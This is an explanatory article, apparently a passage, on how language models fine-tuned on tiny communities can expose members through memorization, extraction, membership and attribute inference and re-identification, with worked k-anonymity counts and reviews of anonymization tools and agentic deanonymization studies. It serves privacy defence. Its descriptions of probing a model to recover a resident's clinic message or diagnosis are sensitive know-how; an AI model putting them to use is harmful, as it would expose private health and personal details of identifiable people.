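# Re-identification and memorization risks when language models are fine-tuned on very small populations

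## How a model fine-tuned on a small community can expose its members

A language model predicts which words are likely to come next in a text, using billions of numbers called weights that developers adjust by training it on very large collections of writing. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights further on a smaller, specialized set of texts, which teaches the model a local vocabulary, a subject or a manner of answering. It can also cause memorization, in which the model retains particular training texts as well as their general patterns, so that those texts can be recovered from the weights. If the texts come from a few hundred people, each person accounts for a noticeable share of the data, and acquaintances need few details to recognize any of them.

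Full fine-tuning changes every weight and needs expensive hardware. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the model and trains small added matrices. For example, if a weight matrix $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, LoRA can train two thin matrices, $B$ (4,096 by 8) and $A$ (8 by 4,096), and the model then computes with $W + BA$. Together, $B$ and $A$ hold 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in $W$.

Fine-tuning is within reach of a small organization. Pon (2024), in *Addressing Data Sovereignty and Empowering Users*, trained a LoRA on material from Disabled American Veterans, a US veterans' organization. Training took about 11 hours on local hardware and produced a 262-megabyte file to go with a 3,630-megabyte model. The model answered 36 of 46 questions about the material correctly with the LoRA and 20 without it. Pon kept a version trained for about 430 passes over the text because its answers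 were more accurate and closer in tone. This version was slightly overfitted, meaning that it stuck very closely to its training texts. That is sensible for an organization's own material, but it would be a concern if the training texts were private messages.

### Who trains models on groups this small

Language projects are the clearest cases of fine-tuning on small communities. According to IBM Research's *Can AI help to promote endangered Indigenous languages?*, 7,000 translated sentences were enough to adapt a large translation model to Nheengatu, an Amazonian language with about 20,000 speakers. That work led to Yẽgatu Digital, a partnership to pilot writing tools in the schools of two Amazon villages, one of about 20 families and the other of about 100. *Can small language models revitalize Indigenous languages?* (Tanner and Kerry, 2025) describes researchers in Jakarta who fine-tune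 a speech recognizer on recordings of the Orang Rimba, an Indigenous people in Indonesia.

One project stopped at the community's request. In 2023 the Tenondé Porã, a Guarani Mbya community on the outskirts of São Paulo, invited researchers from IBM and the University of São Paulo to try writing assistants with its high school students. *Harnessing the Power of Artificial Intelligence to Vitalize Endangered Indigenous Languages* (Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues, 2024) describes 14 workshops over three months and a prototype with a rudimentary dictionary, word prediction and basic translation. The team made the translator by fine-tuning a German-English translator on data from dictionaries, schoolbooks and folk tales. Fast internet had reached the community only a year earlier, and residents were still debating which websites and apps to allow. After the project's four months, the Tenondé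 Porã voiced concern about exposing their language and culture to the internet and asked the researchers to suspend their work while the community deliberated. The researchers did so and assured the community that they had collected no language data. IBM Research gives a different but compatible reason for the suspension, a debate over whether children should learn Guarani Mbya by traditional or digital means.

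Nobody had extracted any individual's secrets, but the worry about the group seems reasonable. Students at the workshops told the researchers that they sometimes wrote in their own language on an online game's public forums to talk privately, and a good translator would end that privacy. The community's decision had limited reach, since dictionaries and books in the language remain in print and *Exploring Performance Variations in Finetuned Translators of Ultra-Low Resource Languages* (2025) still covers translators for Guarani Mbya.

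Small clinics hold far more sensitive text. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) further trained a model on 378,035 notes from 192 small family-medicine practices in the United States, an average of 1,969 per practice. Documented cases of patient associations fine-tuning models look rare, though associations may well be doing so without publishing anything. In *An Underexplored Frontier*, Zhan, Hou and colleagues (2026) found 12 studies of language models in education and communication for people with rare diseases. All 12 used ChatGPT-family models, and only one drew on structured patient data.

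In the published work, the clinic notes are private but cover 26,948 patients, and the Brazilian projects serve very small communities but rely on published sources. Neither covers the harder case of private writing from a few hundred people who know one another, so that case needs an invented example.

### The example village

The worked calculations from here on use an invented village of 300 people. Its residents' association wants an assistant that can answer questions about local history, draft minutes and help people write to the clinic. The association plans to train a LoRA on top of an existing model, using 3,000 short texts it has collected, ten per resident. The texts are oral histories, minutes of meetings and messages to the clinic.

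Its data are tiny by the standards of the field. If each of 3,000 texts has 100 words, they total 300,000 words, or about two megabytes of plain text. A LoRA file the size of Pon's is more than a hundred times larger, so it would have room to store the texts word for word, though this doesn't prove that it would.

### Four ways to expose a resident

Extraction means getting a model to output text from its training data. For example, someone types the first few words of a message to the clinic, and the assistant completes it with the sentences a resident wrote.

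Membership inference means working out from a model's behavior whether a given text or person was in its training data. The usual test relies on a model's tendency to assign a higher probability to text it has trained on. In *TRAP* (2026), a study of how fine-tuned models memorize sensitive details, the attacker computes the probability that the model assigns to, for example, a diagnosis in a note, and labels the note a member if that probability passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more members but also mislabels more non-members, so researchers report an attack's false positive rate (FPR), the share of non-members that it wrongly labels as members. In the village, all 300 residents are in the data, so testing whether a *person* is in it reveals nothing, but testing for a particular text can do harm. A man who suspects that his sister wrote to the clinic about a pregnancy could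 draft the message he imagines and check whether the model assigns it an unusually high probability.

Developers can test their own models in the same way by planting a canary, an artificial text, in the training data and checking whether the model memorizes it.

Attribute inference means using a model to work out an unknown fact about a person. It does not require the model to quote its training data. For example, a user could give the assistant a resident's name and age, ask it to continue a note to the clinic, and compare how likely it is to produce "epilepsy" or "diabetes". *TRAP* includes a version of this comparison that ranks the true value against decoys of the same type.

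Re-identification means linking a record without a name to the person it describes. For example, if an assistant retells an oral history about a drowned ferryman with every name removed, a reader from the community may still know at once whose father he was. The reader can recognize him from quasi-identifiers, details such as age or occupation that don't name anyone but can single someone out in combination. The usual test is k-anonymity, which requires every record to share its quasi-identifier values with at least k − 1 others.

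These attacks feed one another. Extraction may yield a message with no name on it, and re-identification then supplies the name.

### What anonymization and differential privacy promise

Anonymization means altering data until nobody can realistically connect them to a particular person. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the European Union's privacy regulators, restated this test in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, issued for public consultation in July 2026. Under the guidelines, identifying people means distinguishing them from others in a given context, so that someone could treat them differently, even without knowing their names. The guidelines give the example of a street where many people wear black suits and many walk dogs, but only one person does both. The chance of identification must be insignificant in practice for every person in the dataset,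 though it need not be zero. An archive covering 300 villagers is therefore not anonymous if five of them remain recognizable.

The UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, also takes context into account. Its guidance *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* notes that a year of birth may single someone out within a family but not within a school class. The risk in a village lies somewhere between the two.

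Differential privacy (DP) takes another route. It places a condition on the procedure that produces an output, in this case the training of a model, and leaves aside whether the output looks anonymous. In plain words, it is a guarantee that adding or removing one unit of data changes the probability of any output only slightly. Formally, a randomized procedure $M$ satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one unit and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

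$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta .$$

The guarantee is stronger when ε and δ are smaller. ε limits how much the probabilities can differ, and δ allows a small additional difference.

The definition directly limits membership inference. *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025) expresses this limit in terms of an attacker's two kinds of error, false alarms and missed members, which cannot both be small. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, an attack with a false positive rate of 1% can catch at most 2.7% of members, since $e^1 \approx 2.7$. With ε = 8, the same calculation gives a ceiling far above 100%, so it rules out almost nothing at that error rate. Both figures describe the worst case, and real attacks may catch far fewer members.

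How well a differential privacy (DP) guarantee protects people depends on its privacy unit, which may be one text, one person or one household. If a village resident contributes ten texts, a guarantee that covers one text at a time protects the resident much less than its ε suggests. Developers usually train language models with DP using DP-SGD, which limits each unit's influence on every update and adds random noise.

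The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) now reasons in a similar way. It proposes running the anonymization twice, with and without the records of a man called John Smith, to decide whether a conclusion about him comes from his data. If the conclusion follows either way, it reflects the population at large rather than his records. This test works well for a city, but less well for a village of 300, where the other 299 people include his wife and brothers, and their texts may reveal the same thing about him in both runs.

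### The stranger and the neighbor

How well each of these protections works depends on what the attacker already knows. A stranger who has never been to the village works from the model's output and a web search, perhaps run by an AI agent. A neighbor already knows the residents' ages, jobs and family ties, and when they visit the clinic.

Research on text privacy focuses on attackers who don't know the people in the text, and recent studies consider much more capable attackers of this kind. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), researchers took real online profiles, removed names, handles and personal links, kept details such as institutions and interests, and asked an AI agent with web search to find the owner. Li and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, built a tool that rewrites text to resist such agents and tested it on interview transcripts.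 In *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025), the attacker is anyone who has the cleaned text and a strong language model. *AgentDoxx* (2026) aims to fill a gap left by earlier defenses, which had been tested only against models without web search. In all four papers, the attacker starts with the text and adds information from a model or the web.

A practical reason for this is that researchers can rerun a web search but cannot easily list what a cousin knows. The ICO advises organizations to consider recorded information first, because it is easier to establish that a record is available than to work out what someone knows.

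The EDPB lists partners, friends, colleagues and neighbors among those who may be able to identify a person, and notes that they often have extra information but limited access to the data. That limited access usually reduces the risk, but in the village, neighbors would have access through the assistant the association is building for them. Running everything locally does not help much either. Pon argues that a LoRA on hardware the community controls protects its data from breaches and from attacks that reverse-engineer training text through prompts. That argument works well for strangers, who would never reach the machine, but residents would use it every day.

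US health-privacy rules run into the same difficulty. Under the "Safe Harbor" method described by HHS, the federal health department, an organization strips 18 types of identifier, including location codes for populations under 20,000. Removing the village's name would make a stranger's search harder, but it wouldn't hinder the neighbor, who already knows which village it is. The data also don't meet the standard if the organization has actual knowledge that someone could identify a person from what remains. The Network for Public Health Law (2020) gives the example of a recipient who would recognize a family member in the data. Among 300 villagers, a recipient would normally be in that position.

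The clinic study by Ronaghi and colleagues comes closest to measuring the gap between the two adversaries. They prompted their model with different amounts of knowledge about a patient and checked whether the note it generated disclosed a sensitive diagnosis, such as HIV or depression. They scored the results by AUROC, the probability that an attack ranks a random patient who has the diagnosis above one who does not; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An attacker who knew only public facts (age, gender, marital status, occupation and number of children) averaged 0.528. With the patient's name, date of birth, last visit date, provider and practice, which a household member or another patient might know, the average rose to 0.739. They also ran the attacks on matched patients whose notes the model had never trained on. Training added 0.223 for the better-informed attacker and made no difference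 for the one with public facts, so much of the better-informed attacker's success came from the training notes.

The notes in that study still contained names, and the researchers deliberately chose patients with at least one sensitive diagnosis, so a village that cleaned its texts first might expose its members less. But the clinical model was trained for only three passes over its notes, while Pon's was trained for more than 400 passes over its text. The village association has 3,000 short texts and needs an assistant that gets local facts right, so it would be tempted to train for more than three passes.

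## Counting how many people can be recognized from a few details

The residents' association can estimate how recognizable its members are before it trains anything, because this depends on the residents and on what an attacker knows about them. Suppose a text no longer contains any names but still gives its author's sex and age. If only one of the 300 residents fits, a neighbor who knows everyone's age can identify the author.

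### Ages, sexes and occupations in the village

Take 80 possible ages and two sexes. That makes 160 combinations, or cells, and for now each resident is equally likely to land in any of them. Pick one resident, a woman of 43. Any other resident lands in a different cell with probability 1 − 1/160, and she is alone only if all 299 others do so. Multiplying the probabilities gives

$$P(\text{alone}) = \left(1-\frac{1}{\text{cells}}\right)^{n-1} = \left(1-\frac{1}{160}\right)^{299} \approx 0.15 .$$

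With 160 possible combinations of details, or cells, about 46 of the 300 residents are alone in their cell. If the text also gives one of ten occupations, there are 1,600 cells and about 249 residents (83%) are alone. In a city of 300,000, the same 1,600 cells would hold about 188 people each, and practically nobody would be alone.

Residents can be exposed even if they are not alone in their cell. A neighbor who narrows the field to three people can guess, and will be right a third of the time. The same assumptions can be used to calculate the average success rate of such guesses and the proportion of residents who share a cell with fewer than four others.

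| What the text gives away | Cells | Residents alone in their cell | Residents in a group of fewer than five | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex and decade of age | 16 | almost none | almost none | 5% |
| Sex and exact age | 160 | 15% | 88% | 45% |
| Sex, exact age and occupation | 1,600 | 83% | almost all | 91% |

Replacing exact ages with decades makes people much harder to recognize when sex is the only other detail. With occupation included, there are again 8 decades × 2 sexes × 10 occupations = 160 cells, so the middle row applies.

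Real populations are not spread evenly across cells, since some cells are impossible (no six-year-old is a nurse) and others are crowded. Suppose half the residents are farmers and the rest divide evenly among the other nine occupations. Then about 39% of the farmers are alone in their cell, compared with 90% of everyone else, and the share for all residents falls from 83% to 65%. Crowding makes farmers harder to identify, but the only vet can still be identified by occupation alone.

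In *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019) give each person their own probability instead of assuming that every combination of details is equally likely (1/cells). They write $p(x)$ for the chance that a random member of the population has exactly the details $x$. In a population of $n$ people, someone with those details is then unique with probability $(1-p(x))^{n-1}$. They estimate $p(x)$ with a statistical model that learns how common each value is and how the values go together. When they trained the model on 1% of a US census population, about 5% of the records it rated more than 95% likely to be unique were not unique.

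Their best-known example is William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts whose medical records the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found in a supposedly anonymous hospital dataset in 1997. By their estimate, his ZIP code (the US postal code), date of birth and sex gave Sweeney a 77% chance of having the right man. If the records had also included his number of children (five), a detail most people in a village know about their neighbors, the chance would have been 99.8%.

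The study responded to a common defense of anonymized data. Most datasets cover only part of a population, so someone who finds a matching record can't be sure that no one outside the dataset also matches. Rocher and colleagues showed that a match can still be nearly certain. The defense doesn't apply to the village at all, because the data include all 300 residents, so a record that is unique in the data is also unique in the village.

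An attacker also needs a list that connects details to names. In *Evaluating Common De-Identification Heuristics for Personal Health Information*, El Emam, Jabbouri and colleagues (2006) tried to build such lists for Ontario from public sources. They succeeded for doctors and lawyers, whose professional bodies publish membership lists, but not for the whole population. They also named the attacker's acquaintances as a possible source, and an attacker who lives in a village may well know everyone in the data.

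### What k-anonymity can do with 300 people

k-anonymity turns the count into a requirement. With k = 5, every record must share its quasi-identifier values with at least four others, so an attacker who knows those values has at most a one in five chance of picking the right record. Data holders usually achieve this by generalization, which replaces exact values with broader ones, and by suppression, which deletes values that are still too rare. Five is a convention. HHS's *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* sets no universal value for k and leaves the choice to an expert who considers the likely recipients.

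Since each group needs at least five people, 300 residents can form at most 60 groups. Ten occupations and two sexes make 20 combinations, which leaves room for three age bands, roughly young, middle-aged and old. Even then, all 60 groups meet the minimum only if each has exactly five members. If residents were assigned at random to 60 equally likely groups, more than a quarter of the residents would be in a group of fewer than five. A city of 300,000 could have 60,000 groups under the same rule.

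Critics of k-anonymity have mostly considered larger datasets. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez (2025) defend the method against them in *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models*, but some of their replies are more convincing than others when applied to a population the size of a village.

Critics first object that someone must decide in advance which details an attacker might know. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez answer that a data holder who is in doubt can treat every detail as a quasi-identifier, and that k-anonymity still alters only the records with rare combinations. This would be prudent in the village, since neighbors know who broke a hip in March and the medical details can themselves identify people. But each extra detail multiplies the number of possible combinations, and there are only 60 groups to cover them.

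k-anonymity also does not stop an attacker from learning something about a whole group. Sondeck and Laurent (2025), in *Practical and Ready-to-Use Methodology*, a paper on measuring re-identification risk, give a small table in which every record has at least two doubles. All three men in their twenties have a cold, so an attacker who knows that a man of that age is in the table learns his diagnosis without finding his record. The usual remedies are l-diversity, which requires several different sensitive values in each group, and t-closeness, which requires each group's mix of values to resemble the mix in the whole dataset.

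Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez consider these remedies adequate, though they warn that l-diversity can backfire when a condition is rare. The problem is worse in a small population. Suppose three of the 300 villagers have epilepsy, which is 1%. In any group of five that includes one of them, the rate is at least 20%, so a neighbor who places someone in that group learns that the person is far more likely than the average villager to have epilepsy. Lowering the rate to 2% would take a group of 50, and the village could form only six groups of that size.

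A more technical attack, which a 2022 study called downcoding, can sometimes undo generalization if the attacker knows that the data holder blurred each record no more than necessary. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez reply that hardly anyone generalizes this way. They also recommend a stricter definition, probabilistic k-anonymity, which limits the attacker's chance of a correct link to 1/k, whatever other named data the attacker holds. A data holder can meet it by, for example, shuffling ages among the members of each group. This seems a sound repair, but it doesn't make a small population any larger.

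They concede that two k-anonymous releases about the same people can together provide no protection. Suppose one release places a resident among the women in their forties and another places her among the teachers. If she is the only person in both groups, the two releases together identify her. The association would have this problem if it updated its data every year, as it probably would.

### One rare detail is enough

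The members of a small population may live all over a country. People with a rare disease, for example, may meet only online, where they often write under their own names. *Participation in patient support forums* (Gow, Moffatt and Blackport, 2020) examined how easily someone could pick such people out of anonymized US health records.

Researchers selected 80 patients with eight rare diseases, including cystic fibrosis and Huntington's disease. Each patient had told their story on a public website or in an open Facebook support group, and no more than three came from any one site. The researchers then searched social media, obituaries, marriage records and an online directory for each person's age, sex, marital status and place of residence. From census tables, they estimated how many people in the United States shared those details, using the first three digits of the ZIP code for location.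 They multiplied that number by the share of the population with the disease.

Before the final step, no patient was in a group of fewer than five. After it, 59 of the 80 patients (73.75%) were. For 46 of them, the estimated group was smaller than one person, so each was probably the only match in the country. When the researchers ran the same analysis on ten people with multiple sclerosis, which affects about a million Americans, none was in a group of fewer than five.

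These figures are estimates of exposure, since Gow and colleagues did not try to find anyone in real health records. The sample is small, and they chose diseases with a high public profile, so the share may not hold for rare diseases in general. They also rounded group sizes upward where the census figures were uncertain, which may make the figures understate exposure.

The village's small population is the greater concern. At a rate of one million cases among 327 million people, a village of 300 would have about one resident with multiple sclerosis. A diagnosis shared by many people across a country can therefore identify someone in the village, even if the text gives neither age nor sex.

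Gow and colleagues had planned to include a ninth disease but dropped it because its main Facebook group was private. The privacy setting kept the researchers out, but it wouldn't have hidden anything from a fellow member.

### Why US health rules draw a line at 20,000 people

The best-known population threshold comes from the Safe Harbor method in HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, which lets an organization keep the first three digits of a ZIP code only if the area they cover has more than 20,000 people. *Twenty Years of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act* (Krzyzanowski and Manson, 2022) traces where the number came from. After Sweeney's match, which needed only a $20 voter list, HHS proposed in 1999 to remove all locations smaller than a state. Researchers who map disease could have done little with such data, and after public comments HHS looked for a compromise.

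The US Census Bureau released individual records only for areas of at least 100,000 people. HHS chose a lower threshold of 20,000, based on two simulation studies. In one, which used six demographic details per person, enlarging the area beyond about 20,000 people added little protection. In the other, which used a population of 25,000, 25% of records were unique when they contained nine details, and 10% were unique without occupation. HHS accepted the lower threshold because it reasoned that data stripped of the listed identifiers would have few demographic details left.

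The village's population is 67 times smaller than the threshold. In the worked example, 20,000 people would average 12.5 per cell across the 1,600 cells, while the village has about one person for every five cells. The reasoning about six details also doesn't apply to the village's texts, since an oral history can easily mention a dozen.

The rule lets an organization share data about villagers but requires it to list them under a larger area. In 2020 the average three-digit ZIP area had 397,372 people. Using a larger area works reasonably well in a national research dataset, but much less well for the village assistant, because its users already know which village it covers. The rule also applies only to health care providers, insurers, data clearinghouses and the businesses that work for them, so a residents' association would normally fall outside it. The threshold is mainly useful to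 the association for seeing how much its situation differs from the one HHS had in mind.

### Why a technique that fails in a city can work in a village

All of these counts concern details that an attacker matches exactly. Attackers can also match faces, movements or writing styles, for which nobody can list the cells. *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) gives a formula for how all such techniques weaken as the population grows. The formula predicts correctness, the share of people a technique identifies correctly, which is also what the last column of the village table shows.

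The formula needs two numbers besides the population size. One is the entropy of the details, which measures how much information they carry on average. The other is tail complexity, which measures how unevenly people are spread across groups. It is −1 for a perfectly even spread, like the one in the village example, and rises to 1 when many people have very rare combinations of details. Rocher and colleagues found that estimates using entropy alone, which treat the spread as even, had errors about 11 times as large as estimates using both numbers.

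A researcher measures a technique's accuracy in a few small groups, fits the formula's two parameters to the results, and uses it to forecast accuracy at other group sizes. If a technique correctly identifies 99% of people in a group of 100 and 80% in a group of 1,000, the forecast for 10,000 is 21%. Rocher and colleagues tested the formula on 476 such curves. Their forecasts for populations ten times larger than those measured were off by about five percentage points for exact matching and ten for machine-learning methods.

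Some identification techniques lose accuracy much faster than others as the population grows. By this forecast, one face-recognition system would still identify 62% of people from a single photograph among everyone on Earth. Identifying authors from their writing works very well in small groups but gets worse quickly beyond 100 to 1,000 candidates. That is reassuring for nearly everyone on a national scale, but the technique may still work in a village of 300 if the attacker has samples of the residents' writing, as neighbors who exchange messages do. Deleting ages and occupations would not remove the clues in a person's writing style.

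Correctness is an average, and Rocher and colleagues warn against treating a low value as safe. Even at 5%, some people are identifiable, and the average doesn't show which ones.

### Counting from free text

The association's data are stories, minutes and messages, so nobody has sorted the details into columns. In *Probabilistic Reasoning with LLMs for Privacy Risk Estimation*, Zheng, Das and colleagues (2025) had language models sort such details and estimate k, here the number of people in the world who match everything a text reveals about its author.

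BRANCH estimates how many people match the personal details in a post. A language model picks out the details and puts them in an order that makes statistics easy to find. For example, it puts "works in tech" before "woman" because the share of tech workers who are women is easier to look up than the share of women who work in tech. The model then decides which details depend on one another, turns each into a question, such as what share of a town's tech workers are mothers, and estimates the answers. A program multiplies these shares by the population. The model has to account for dependence because related details rule out fewer people than they seem to. If it treats autism and social anxiety as unrelated, it will estimate too few matching people, since autistic people are more likely to have social anxiety.

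Zheng and colleagues tested BRANCH on Reddit posts and chatbot conversations for which human annotators had worked out k from published statistics. About 73% of its estimates were within a factor of five of the annotators' figure. That margin is sensible for numbers in the millions but too coarse for a village. If three residents match a text, any estimate from one to 15 would count as correct, so a correct estimate could fall on either side of k = 5. Newer models may estimate better, but they would still lack statistics about a place with 300 inhabitants.

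The paper's definition of an attacker suits the village well. An estimate of k = 1 means that someone who knows the circumstances, such as a friend, could name the writer, not that anyone on the internet could.

The association can get a more accurate count than any model because it knows its residents. Someone could list the details in each text and count how many residents fit all of them. The counts would probably be low. The posts and conversations in the BRANCH study revealed about four details each. If a text from a village of 300 has four unrelated details and each fits one resident in five, the expected number of other residents who match is 299/625, or about 0.5. In a city of 300,000 it would be about 480. An association that left out every text with fewer than five matches might have almost nothing to train on, so it would have to change the texts.

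## Removing identifying details from the training text

The association's collection includes oral histories such as this one, invented along with the village:

> My father Josef Lindner ran the ferry below the mill until the night of 14 March 1968, when the cable snapped and he went in after the vet's boy. They got the boy out, but not him. My mother kept the lamp on the landing lit for a year, and then she married his brother Karl, which people had plenty to say about. I was nine, the eldest of four. Father always said the river lends but doesn't give, and I still say it to my grandchildren when they go down to the landing. Ring 555-0142 to see his photograph.

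The teller is now in her late sixties. To remove identifying details from her text, the association would mask the names and numbers, generalize other details, have a language model rewrite the rest, and then try to re-identify her from the result.

### Masking names and numbers

Most cleaning tools use named entity recognition (NER), in which a model trained on labeled examples marks the words that refer to people, places and dates. They also use fixed patterns to find phone numbers and email addresses. The tools then replace each item they find with a placeholder or a realistic substitute, a step known as pseudonymization.

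Many tools look for the items on HIPAA's Safe Harbor list. *Automated de-identification of free-text medical records* lists them for medical notes, including names, places smaller than a state, every part of a date except the year, ages over 89, and phone and record numbers. In the ferry story, these are "Josef Lindner", "Karl", "14 March" and the phone number, or six words in a hundred. The drowning and the widow's second marriage stay in the text, so a neighbor could still recognize the story.

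Even substitute names can reveal something about the originals. *TuGeBiC* (2022), a collection of Turkish-German conversations, replaced names by hand but kept each name's first letter and vowel pattern so that Turkish suffixes would still fit. That is sensible for linguistic research, but in the village, if 20 initials were equally common, a first letter would narrow 300 residents to 15, and the teller's sex would halve that number.

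Replacing names usually does little harm to a model. According to *Using Membership Inference Attacks to Evaluate Privacy Preserving* (2024), such words rarely matter for fine-tuning, but much of the evidence comes from clinical text, where a model has no use for patients' names. A heritage assistant does need names, because people will ask it questions such as who ran the ferry.

Developers have usually scored cleaning tools by recall, the share of identifiers that a tool masks. Recall gives every identifier the same weight, so a tool can score well by hiding everyone's sex while missing some birth dates. *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) instead measured how easily an attacker could still identify the person after masking.

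The researchers took 100 people from US census survey data, choosing those who could almost certainly be identified from five details, such as birth date, state and occupation. They added one invented direct identifier to each, such as a name or phone number, and had GPT-4.1 write a text containing the details, for example a transcript of a medical appointment. After a tool had cleaned the text, GPT-4.1 tried to guess the details from what was left. If it recovered the direct identifier, the person counted as re-identified. Otherwise, the researchers used Rocher and colleagues' 2019 method to estimate the chance of picking the right person out of the whole US population, and counted the person as re-identified if that chance was above one in five, which corresponds to k = 5.

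Some texts gave the details in standard form, some used slang or odd formatting, and some only implied them. The table shows the share of people the attacker re-identified.

| Cleaning method | Standard form | Unusual form | Only implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| Presidio (Microsoft's open-source tool) | 41% | 77% | 30% |
| Azure (Microsoft's commercial service) | 22% | 33% | 21% |
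| GPT-4.1 with a masking prompt from Anthropic | 26% | 58% | 19% |
| Average of all tools | 44% | 69% | 28% |

Azure did best partly because it deleted a lot of harmless text. When details were in a standard format, the tools caught most names and numbers, and the remaining risk came mainly from combinations of other details. When the formatting was unusual, NER tools missed the names and numbers. Cleaning hardly helped with implied details, but the attacker also missed many of those in the uncleaned texts. A neighbor who read about a lamp on the landing would understand what it implied.

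On a subset of standard-form texts, Presidio's failure rate was 48% in English, 88% in Spanish and 86% in Chinese, while GPT-4.1 did about equally well in all three. NER tools will probably do even worse in languages with few speakers.

Masking every identifier on the Safe Harbor list may not be enough either. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) re-identified individual patients from notes scrubbed this way. They argue that the rule suits tables but does not cover the clues that remain in prose, which language models can pick up.

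### Generalizing the details that remain

Researchers who publish interviews have long removed identifying details by hand. *Welcoming is not a verb, it's a methodology*, a study of health and support services for migrants in South Africa, had a small sample. Its researchers reviewed participant codes, jobs, organizations and quotations together, since a harmless quotation might identify someone when it appears beside a job title. They then grouped years of experience into broader bands, made job titles less specific, and cut case details that their argument did not need.

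Applied to the ferry story, the same treatment gives something like this:

> My father worked on the river until a night in the 1960s, when something broke and he went in after a child. They got the child out, but not him. My mother kept a lamp lit for a year, and then she married his brother, which people had plenty to say about. Father always said the river lends but doesn't give, and I still say it to my grandchildren.

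A stranger who didn't know which village this version came from probably couldn't identify anyone in it. But it still contains an unusual event, and broader categories do little to hide one. Saunders, Kitzinger and Kitzinger (2015), in *Anonymising interview data*, faced this problem when they interviewed relatives of people in vegetative states and wanted to protect the families without losing the detail of their accounts. A companion article, *Participant Anonymity in the Internet Age*, gives an invented example. A mother finds it horrific to consider withdrawing tube feeding because her daughter once had anorexia, and a court transcript online mentions the same fact. That detail would identify the mother, the daughter, other relatives and the health professionals in the interview. The researchers sometimes changed such details when the account did not depend on them.

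A sociologist can change identifying details without affecting the argument, but a heritage assistant trained on changed details would give residents false history, and older residents would notice the errors.

### Rewriting the text and attacking the result

Language models can find identifying clues that no list of categories covers. The simplest method is to ask a model once to anonymize a text. An iterative method is to have a model guess the author's attributes, as an attacker would, then use a separate prompt to have it rewrite the passages that revealed them, and repeat until the guesses fail.

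The iterative method's protection depends heavily on knowing which attributes the attacker will look for. When Krčo and colleagues gave it all 15 attributes in their benchmark, the attacker re-identified only 2% of people from standard-form texts. When they gave it five of the 15, chosen at random, the figure was 44%, no better than with the average one-pass tool. For the village, the list would have to include details such as who drowned and who married whom.

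Li, Wen and Li, in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, tried to fix this by having an AI agent with web search write the list. Their tool, AURA, starts with eight standard attributes, such as age and occupation, and the agent adds whatever else in the transcript could identify the speaker. A model then guesses and rewrites as before, and AURA compares the rewritten text with the original to find the passages that changed. It blanks only those passages, drafts several sets of replacements, and chooses among them first by how much they leak and then by how much useful information they keep.

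The researchers tested AURA on 53 real interviews about people's work with AI, chosen from 1,250 because an agent could already identify the speaker. Three AI agents with web search then tried to identify the speakers from the cleaned versions. To measure how much information the cleaning lost, the researchers counted how many pairings of a fact about the speaker with a fact about what they said a reader could still recover.

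| Method | Speakers re-identified, out of 53 | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite, detailed prompt | 23–33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite, short prompt | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| Iterative rewriting, eight attributes | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA with the agent's list | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |
| Random word replacement, strictest setting | 0 | 0% |

The ranges cover the three attackers. The detailed prompt told the model what to preserve as well as what to change, and the rewritten text kept enough detail to identify about half the speakers. Random word replacement has a formal DP guarantee for each word, but at its strictest setting it left no useful information. AURA offers the best compromise here, though it loses about a quarter of the information.

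The results of the wider evaluation in *AgentDoxx* can be checked more reliably because the researchers knew every speaker's identity in advance. They generated 822 synthetic interviews from facts about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to pages about themselves. The best AI agents identified about 48% of these people, and some models identified 15–28% without web search, from what they had learned in training.

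For the cleaning tests, the researchers used 143 interviews whose speakers had already been identified by at least one attacker. On average, the 12 attackers identified 75.1% of these speakers before cleaning and 62.0% after Presidio masked the named entities. At least one attacker still identified the speaker in 85.3% of the interviews. Presidio changed only 0.42% of the characters, since most clues were ordinary phrases, such as a role mentioned next to a project and a time span.

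Two heavier treatments roughly halved the attackers' success. In one, a small model trained on past attacks to locate identifying passages redacted 2.64% of the characters, which lowered the average success rate to 35.1%. The other replaced true details with plausible false ones and lowered the rate to 34.2%. Several attackers noticed contradictions in the altered interviews, attributed them to transcription errors, and still named the right person. A neighbor who knew the rest of the story would probably also dismiss a wrong date as an error.

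### Reading these scores for a village

*RAT-Bench* estimates risk in the US population of about 340 million. At k = 5, the details left in a text can narrow that population by a factor of 68 million before the text fails, compared with a factor of only 60 for the village. The text with four details that matched fewer than one other villager would match some 544,000 Americans, so it would pass easily.

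The benchmark's rates are also higher than they would be for ordinary Americans, because Krčo and colleagues deliberately chose people who were easy to identify. Its results are more useful for comparing tools and seeing which kinds of detail they miss than for estimating rates in any real group.

The results of the two agent studies depend on what is on the web. In the *AgentDoxx* experiments, agents named the right person in 91.2% of cases once that person had appeared in a search result, so the hard part was finding the page. A villager who has never appeared online may therefore be much safer from these agents than the scores suggest. A neighbor could identify the villager without a web page, but none of these studies tested identification by neighbors.

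*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* tested how the number of candidates affects re-identification. The experiment split Reddit users' histories in two, left a year's gap between the halves, and used language models to match them. Among 10,000 candidates, the models matched a third of the users while getting 99% of their matches right. Success fell steadily with each tenfold increase in the pool, so it should be considerably higher among 300 people, given enough writing from each.

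The same experiment shows why it matters whether the author is among the candidates at all. If $\pi$ is the share of texts whose author is in the pool, the share of the attacker's matches that are correct is
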